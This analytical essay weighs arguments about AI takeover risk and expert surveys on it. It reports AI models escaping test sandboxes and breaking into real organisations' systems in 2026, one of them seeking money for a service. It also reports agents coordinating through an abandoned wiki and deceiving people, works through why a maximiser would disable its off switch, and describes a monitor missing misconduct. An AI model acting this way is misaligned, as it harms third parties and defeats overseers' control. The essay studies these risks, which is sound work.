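Brooks's objection is stronger against the claim that such a machine is likely. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and engineers do not choose goals at random. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that valued only calculating digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. This was a natural view in 2012, when many people expected programmers to write a machine's goals by hand. Language models instead learn from human writing, and companies then train them to follow people's intentions.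 It is now fairly easy to build a machine that can explain what people value, but only observing its conduct can show whether it will act on that explanation under pressure.

### Why different goals lead to the same sub-goals

Pursuing a harmless goal can still cause harm. Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that capable agents with very different goals will have the same sub-goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. He discusses five: staying in operation, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more computers.

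An AI could have these tendencies without having feelings. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives", but Bostrom avoids the phrase because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with very different aims all fill one in because not doing so would get in the way of those aims.

Bostrom also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it, and it might do without extra intelligence if the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with primitive technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to seek more resources. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for a machine that has no serious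 rivals and can expand easily. He admits that nobody fully understands how the possible presence of other superintelligences would change it.

A machine with a modest goal may still gather resources without limit. Suppose it has to make 32 paperclips and chooses whatever makes success most likely. Once it has made them, it might be 99.9% sure that it counted correctly, and another check or better measuring equipment would make it slightly surer. If checking has no downside for the machine and it has nothing else to do, it will keep checking and gathering equipment forever. Its designers could tell it to stop at 99%, or penalize it for every resource it uses, but they would have to think of this in advance.

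Bostrom also warns against trusting a machine just because it has behaved well so far. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people only because that is currently the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits without people, it would stop cooperating at once. A long record of good conduct is weak evidence of what a machine will do when its situation changes, though the evidence is stronger if people have tested the machine in many different situations.

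### A badly specified objective

Russell argues that an AI could be dangerous even with a more ordinary goal than calculating pi. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, and the machine will sacrifice that thing whenever doing so improves its score. Russell's real-life example is social media, where algorithms learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences.

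In a simple invented example, a farmer has a machine that decides how much water to pump from a river, and she tells it to maximise the harvest. Each unit of water adds 10 points to the harvest. Pumping w units also does damage to the river that she would count as 2w² points, but she forgot to mention this. The machine's score is 10w, while the result is worth 10w − 2w² to the farmer.

| Water pumped (w) | Machine's score | Value to the farmer |
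|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −100 |

The best amount for the farmer is 2.5 units. If the pump can move only 2 units, the mistake in the objective does her no harm, and a trial with that pump would make the machine look safe. If the pump can move 10, the machine gets its highest score by ruining the river. The objective is the same in both cases, but the machine has more power to pursue it in the second. It would ruin the river without any malice towards the farmer or the fish, and switching it off afterwards would not bring back any fish that had died.

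The same figures show why the off switch could become an obstacle. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the farmer will notice the damage at 5 units and turn the machine off. The machine's expected score is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. If it disables the switch, it will score 100. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring option will therefore disable the switch if it can.

The farmer could repair this objective by adding a term for the river. Russell worries that people would have to do the same for everything they value before the machine became powerful enough for an omission to matter. He concludes that machines should not be given fixed objectives. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues studied a machine that is unsure what people want and treats a person's decision to switch it off as information.

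Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that its plan will gain the farmer 100 points and a 40% chance that it will lose her 100. If the machine disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If it leaves the decision to the farmer, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will stop a bad one. The expected value then rises to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone.

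That result depends on the farmer's judgement. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, the value of letting her decide falls to 60 − 100e, which is below 20 when she is wrong more than 40% of the time. A machine that understood her interests much better than she did might therefore overrule her. It would also have no incentive to defer once it was certain that its plan was good. Russell's proposal makes the problem look solvable in principle, but it does not guarantee that a superintelligence would stay correctable.

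### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

Yampolskiy goes further than Russell, who calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that people will not be able to control a superintelligence fully and safely. He imagines a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger wherever it judges best, perhaps to a gym, without waiting for an order. The car becomes more helpful at each stage, but the passenger has less say over where it goes.

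This is a trade-off, though people accept it all the time. A patient lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation and can still choose another surgeon next time. The trade-off becomes dangerous if people cannot take the power back, and the rest of the argument has to establish that they cannot.

Yampolskiy also argues from logic that an AI ordered to disobey cannot comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but no person can either, and nobody's safety depends on that order. He adds that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something harmful. Someone could write a program that runs any other program to its end and then does harm. A procedure that always detected harm would reveal whether the other program ever stops, and so would solve the halting problem, which is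 impossible.

Engineers, however, only have to check the program they intend to run, not every possible program, and they can choose one that is easy to check. Neural networks are far from easy to check. This is a serious practical difficulty with current methods, but it does not prove that control is impossible.

A better argument is that even a small risk adds up if it never goes away. Yampolskiy told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that controlling a superintelligence would be like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. A 1% chance of disaster each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But if safety research halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total risk would never exceed 2%. The argument therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than the machines' abilities, which is an empirical question.

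Yampolskiy wants anyone who builds an AI more capable than people to show first that control is possible. That demand is reasonable, since the builder imposes the risk on everyone else. But it gives no reason to be certain of disaster if somebody builds one anyway.

### Whether intelligence brings autonomy

Etzioni made the sceptics' most direct challenge in a 2014 essay, where he argued that the fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting an intelligent machine to start pursuing its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start doing its own calculations. A program can have either intelligence or autonomy without the other. A computer virus spreads without anyone's help but is not intelligent. A chess program can beat the world champion but won't play again until someone starts another game.

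Etzioni is right about this, and the orthogonality thesis supports him, since it implies that intelligence does not come with any particular goal. But the case for danger does not assume that machines will invent their own goals. People would supply the badly specified objective that Dafoe and Russell warned about, as the farmer does when her machine ruins the river by doing exactly what she told it to do.

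Etzioni could reply that a calculator also has an objective of a sort, but does nothing to get more electricity. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". A system that answers one question and then stops has no such goal, however clever its answers are. If people built only systems of that kind, most of the argument from instrumental convergence would not apply.

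But companies now also sell autonomous agents that work for hours on a task, choose their own steps and use other software without asking, because customers will pay for work they do not have to supervise. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy correctly identifies where the danger comes from, but it would be more reassuring if engineers kept the two apart.

### Whether machines need anything

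Boden's deeper reason for thinking that machines would not take over was that computers have no needs, cravings or desires, as she argued in *Robot says: Whatever*, an essay for *Aeon* (2018). In her view, things matter to living beings because they have to find food and avoid injury to stay alive, whereas nothing matters to a computer. She wrote that if a computer follows a goal, human goals can always explain why. The computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly expects machines to lack an instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of an "alpha male" onto intelligence.

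Russell replies that the same behaviour will appear whether or not engineers build in such desires, as a sub-goal of whatever objective they do build in. Being switched off is not bad in itself for a machine, but it would prevent the machine from finishing its task. Similarly, a chess program defends its king without craving victory. On this view, Boden could be completely right about what matters to computers and still be wrong about what they would do.

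Boden's defenders can argue that a machine without feelings may lack persistence. Hunger keeps an animal looking for food after a hundred failures, even in situations evolution never prepared it for. A machine with no stake in the outcome might give up when a task becomes difficult, or switch to something else, as early AI agents often did. Russell's argument assumes that the machine pursues its objective persistently, and observing actual systems can show whether training produces that persistence.

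### Whether people could keep machines as tools, or switch them off

In 2026 Etzioni called AI systems "power tools". The engineer Eric Drexler had made a more detailed case for a future in which AI systems are tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get superhuman performance at every task from a large collection of separate AI services, each with a limited job and limited resources. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design, but neither would have any long-term plan for the world. People could even automate AI research this way.

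Russell's answer to Pinker applies here too. A tool that optimises a fixed objective already fits the standard model, and giving it a small job does not remove the gap between its objective and what people value. The example of the 32 paperclips shows how a limited job can lead to unlimited effort. Drexler's best reply is that each service would also have limited time and equipment, so it could not go on checking forever. Such a design would probably be much safer than a single agent with broad powers. It would also be slower and less convenient, since people would have to connect the services and approve the results. Drexler shows that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without dangerous agents, but he cannot show that companies will choose the safer way.

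According to Russell, the most common response among AI researchers is that people can always switch a machine off. Alan Turing had mentioned this possibility but didn't put much faith in it. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. He compares switching off such a machine to beating AlphaGo by "just" putting the stones on the right squares.

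Comparing AI to a stronger player in a game assumes that the game has already begun and that the machine is the stronger side. A sceptic can reply that people can limit what the machine is able to reach, test weaker versions first and turn them off many times before anyone builds one that could resist. This reply is good as long as people know how capable the machine is and notice when it misbehaves. It is weaker once the machine runs things that people cannot do without. Switching it off could then cause enormous harm even if it did not resist, as switching off the internet would today.

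Pinker also trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove any serious danger. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people who point out what might go wrong, so it is odd to cite it as a reason for them to stop. When Etzioni compared people who warn about AI to the weavers who wrecked mechanical looms, Russell replied that a nuclear engineer who asks for control rods is not against electricity. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, so people who want the benefits of AI have a reason to worry about its risks. Russell has the stronger argument here, but it shows only that the worry is reasonable to raise, not that it is correct.

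### What happened when models got out of their tests

Incidents in 2026 provided some evidence of how AI systems behave when an assigned task conflicts with unstated limits. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity found no others as severe.

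All four incidents happened in exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. They did not tell it which systems were off limits. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The models involved behaved quite differently:

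- Claude Mythos 5 planted harmful software that real organisations installed, and then entered a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, despite plenty of evidence that they were real.
- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided that it was a copy. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. When Anthropic re-ran it from the same points, it usually carried on.
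- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 with the evidence edited to show more clearly that the targets were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

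Mythos 5 kept working around obstacles for hours, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a service it needed for the next step. This is evidence against the idea that machines without cravings will not persist. The search for money was resource acquisition as a sub-goal, on a very small scale and with nothing like hunger driving it. The instructions also resemble the farmer's, since they specified what to find but not whose property to respect.

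The models did not behave like pure maximisers, though. A machine that valued only the hidden information would not care whether its target was real, but the research model stopped when it found out that it was. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Some of the models tried to stop the exercise. Their training had evidently given them some concern about doing harm, but under pressure to finish the task they often overrode it or reasoned it away.

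Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task, so none of the incidents supports the idea of a machine secretly plotting to take over. Incidents elsewhere did involve some of these behaviors. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, describes OpenAI agents that used an abandoned wiki as a message board to coordinate, and imitated its administrator's name. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. Moody still calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word does suggest a rebellion against human purposes, when the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, but Russell's argument doesn't require a rebellion.

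Someone could also blame the people who connected the tests to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position Anthropic later walked back. Human error and misaligned conduct both contributed. The models could not have reached anyone without the mistake, but a model that reliably respected other people's systems would have done no harm despite it.

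### Whether training and monitoring are enough

Anthropic then simulated these situations and tested its other models in them. The figures below are the percentage of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action or tried to escape its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
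| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The software that ran the first test was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did serious harm only when they described their surroundings as simulated, which this time was true. These rates therefore don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on both tests, so greater ability does not always make a model more reckless.

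Training seems to explain part of the difference. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, so the company released it, a choice it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, extra training of this kind reduced biased reasoning from an average of about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Sceptics can fairly call this ordinary engineering, in which people find a fault and reduce it. But the company most associated with safety removed a safeguard because the product was more pleasant to use without it, and its tests before release did not reveal the consequences. That is hard to reconcile with Pinker's confidence in the culture of safety.

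The results for monitoring are also mixed. Safeguards that Anthropic uses in its public products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But another monitor, which reviews a model's activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. There was no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to mislead the monitor. This shows that a monitor can fail for reasons its designers did not foresee, though it does not prove Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible.

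None of these models was a superintelligence. They made elementary mistakes about where they were, and people could stop them after noticing the incidents. But Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against what the developers intend. The company acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July, mainly because the models'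 abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. Some examples missing from the public report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

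Sceptics are right that the AI systems of mid-2026 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But METR agreed because the systems' capabilities were limited, and that reason will get weaker as models improve. In November, with much greater access to the company, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's report about AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

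## What surveys of AI experts show

Most of the arguments so far come from a few people who have written about AGI at length. Surveys cover many more researchers, and people on both sides cite them as proof that experts share their view. In 2016, for example, Etzioni and his critics drew opposite conclusions from the same 80 survey answers.

### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are researchers who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied. The percentages below come from AI Impacts, and the numbers of people are calculated from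 them.

| Answer | Fellows | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 74 of the 80 fellows (92.5%) as seeing no threat. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by the same method, Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts consider superintelligence inevitable, since 60 of the 80 expected it at some point.

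Neither headline fits the answers well. Each fellow could give only one answer, and choosing "more than 25 years" did not mean thinking superintelligence inevitable. Someone who saw a 40% chance that it would never come would probably have chosen that answer, and so would someone who was certain it would come in 2045. Dafoe and Russell offered their headline only to show how easily the numbers could support the opposite story, whereas Etzioni meant his. His reading also has the more serious fault, because he never asked about danger. A fellow who feared human extinction in 2050 would have given the same answer as one who looked forward to a golden age in 2500.

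The 113 fellows who did not reply also make the result uncertain. The share of all 193 fellows who thought "never" could be anywhere from about 10% (20 fellows), if none of the non-respondents thought so, to about 69% (133 fellows), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate difference between the two groups would matter. If non-respondents were twice as likely as respondents to think "never", the true figure was about 40%. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because some sceptics may have thought the question too silly to answer, while others may have been glad of a chance to contradict Bostrom.

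In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. He agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, and defended his article as a source of "unique data". He did not answer the objection that his data were not about danger.

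His own position was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, but was neither urgent nor imminent. He and Russell therefore disagreed mainly about whether a danger that distant already called for work.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Etzioni had set out to correct a survey that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom report that survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a lower standard than AGI because the machine doesn't have to be able to carry out every profession. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing.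 They also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad effect | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
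| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's summary reports that experts, taken together, see about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. But people who had chosen to attend AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, made up 42% of the respondents and only 20% of those invited. The two groups made up mainly of technical researchers put the chance at about one in five. That is still a high probability for a disaster, but it is a better guide to what ordinary AI researchers thought in 2013.

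Dafoe and Russell did use replies from the most cited researchers, and reported that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. They did not mention that only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as about 15 people. Etzioni got replies from a larger number of senior researchers and from a larger share of those he approached. His sample was better in these respects, but Müller and Bostrom asked better questions. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so he was not neutral, though anyone can check his argument against the figures.

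Dafoe and Russell also said that the two surveys agree, and they do agree on timing. The most cited researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and their median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people at most professions within 30 years after that. Most of them would presumably have answered "more than 25 years" in 2016, since that meant after 2041.

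The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents thought superintelligence would never come, but only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%. Part of the gap must arise because superintelligence means far surpassing the best minds, while high-level machine intelligence means matching a typical worker. Some of it may also depend on who refused to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

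To check whether the survey had missed other sceptics like Dreyfus, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer, and three replied. Two of the three were highly cited researchers, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average. This gave no sign of missing sceptics, but three people are too few to settle the question, and they may not be typical of those who still refused.

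### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers on a much larger scale. Katja Grace ran its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published answers are from October 2023; in October 2025, Grace's *FAQ* on the method still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, offered to pay them, and received 2,778 responses.

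Respondents estimated how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be, assuming that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Reports that most AI researchers are optimistic and reports that most see a real chance of catastrophe can therefore both be accurate.

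In January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was among the critical responses. The 5% figure was the median of answers that ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism, but the headlines made it sound like a shared belief. Respondents also had to assume that the machines will exist. Someone who sees a 50% chance that they will, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall risk from such machines at 2.5%.

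Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, without that assumption, about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The medians were again 5% or 10%, so the result does not depend on a single wording.

The response rate was only 15%, which in the worst case leaves more room for error than Etzioni's survey did. If 38% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from about 6% to about 91%. A large sample reduces error from chance, but not error from nonresponse.

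Grace gives several reasons to think that the majority who did not respond were not very different from those who did. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so campaigners cannot have made up much of the sample. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability given for extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%.

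This is good evidence that the headline figure does not result from worried people being more likely to take part. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much knowledge. Many of them may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace says that the estimates are rough and mainly useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. They do refute that claim, but a survey of this kind is a poor way to find out whether the true risk is nearer 5% or 0.5%.

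Another survey supports that caution. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Dafoe and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences a similar question, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In the AI Impacts surveys it was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The typical researcher in both groups thought disaster unlikely but possible, but the AI Impacts median was two and a half times as high.

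Expert surveys can be biased even if everyone invited responds. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Few people devote a career to a project they consider hopeless, so some who doubt that AGI is possible even in principle will never publish at an AI conference. The optimistic researchers might also be slow to see their own work as dangerous.

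### What researchers expected after human-level machines

The 2023 survey also covered questions on which Chalmers, McDermott and Russell disagree with their critics. Grace and colleagues asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at all professions once they could do every task. The median answers were 10% within two years of that point and 60% within 30 years. Respondents also considered an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong. Typical researchers were thus fairly sympathetic to Chalmers's slow version of the intelligence explosion and more doubtful about a sudden one.

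Another question summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Among respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at that time than other problems. This is close to Etzioni's position in his interview with Inverse that the concern is reasonable but not urgent. However, 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents could hold this view without thinking safety research the most valuable kind.

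More than half of respondents (55%) also thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Quoting the 5% figure as support for public alarm without this result gives an incomplete picture of respondents' views.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower than the current speed while 39% chose faster. In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the difference between 35% and more than half does not measure that change, because the questions were different.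 A person can feel most optimistic about a particular speed without wanting anyone to enforce it.

The age of the published AI Impacts results also matters because AI has since done something the respondents expected to take much longer. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. The respondents misjudged that gap badly, so their dates need wide margins of error, though they may still be right about the long run.

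### How the wording changes the answer

In the AI Impacts surveys, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. They asked others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable in the same sense. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance.

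| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. The second date should therefore be about the same as the first, or earlier, but it was about 70 years later. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so differences between the groups cannot explain a gap that large.

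Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave a later date for occupations than for tasks. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they had to give one for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Trying to picture machines doing specific jobs may well have made them more cautious. If so, the later date reflects more careful thought. But the exercise may instead have made them fix on the few hardest cases. Part of the gap might also arise because only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

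Answers to the question about tasks also depended on how it was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

Because of these effects, "AI researchers expect machines to outperform them at everything by 2047" and "AI researchers expect it to take until 2116" are both accurate reports of the same survey. Comparisons over time are more reliable because Grace and colleagues kept the wording almost identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer on one version of the question and 48 years closer on the other. Although neither date is reliable, researchers clearly came to expect human-level machines sooner during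 the year in which ChatGPT appeared.

Estimates of very small risks may depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events for comparison gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of almost a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and would probably vary less. Still, in the AI Impacts survey, 47% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, while 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause such a disaster because people could not control it. The second event is one way the first could happen, so the second percentage should be no higher than the first, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

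### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those surveyed, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches (training larger models with more data and computing power) would lead to AGI.

Sceptics often cite this figure, but the question was about a method. Someone who thinks bigger models alone will not be enough can still expect AGI within ten years if they also expect one or two new ideas. The AAAI result shows that many researchers agreed with Boden that AI needed powerful ideas as well as powerful hardware, but it does not show that they shared her view that AGI would probably never come.

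The meaning of "current approaches" is also unclear. By early 2025 companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Two respondents with the same expectations could have given opposite answers if one counted this as a new approach and the other as an extension of the old one. The survey is fairly good evidence that in 2025 most academic researchers rejected the simplest case for AGI, in which companies only have to keep building larger versions of what they have. But it came before the mathematical proofs of 2026, and respondents might be less confident now.

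### Tools and agents

None of these surveys explains why experts disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out. The disagreement is certainly large. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, while LeCun has put it below 1%. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, defining AGI more narrowly than usual as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. The shares who agreed with six of them were:

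| Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
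| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, named "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought AIs would remain tools tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would be enough. People who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are recognisably the positions of Etzioni and Russell, respectively, so their dispute seems to reflect a wider division among AI experts.

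The division is less sharp than the labels make it seem. Field linked two beliefs if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Many respondents must also have held views from both sides. If 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both. These views are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

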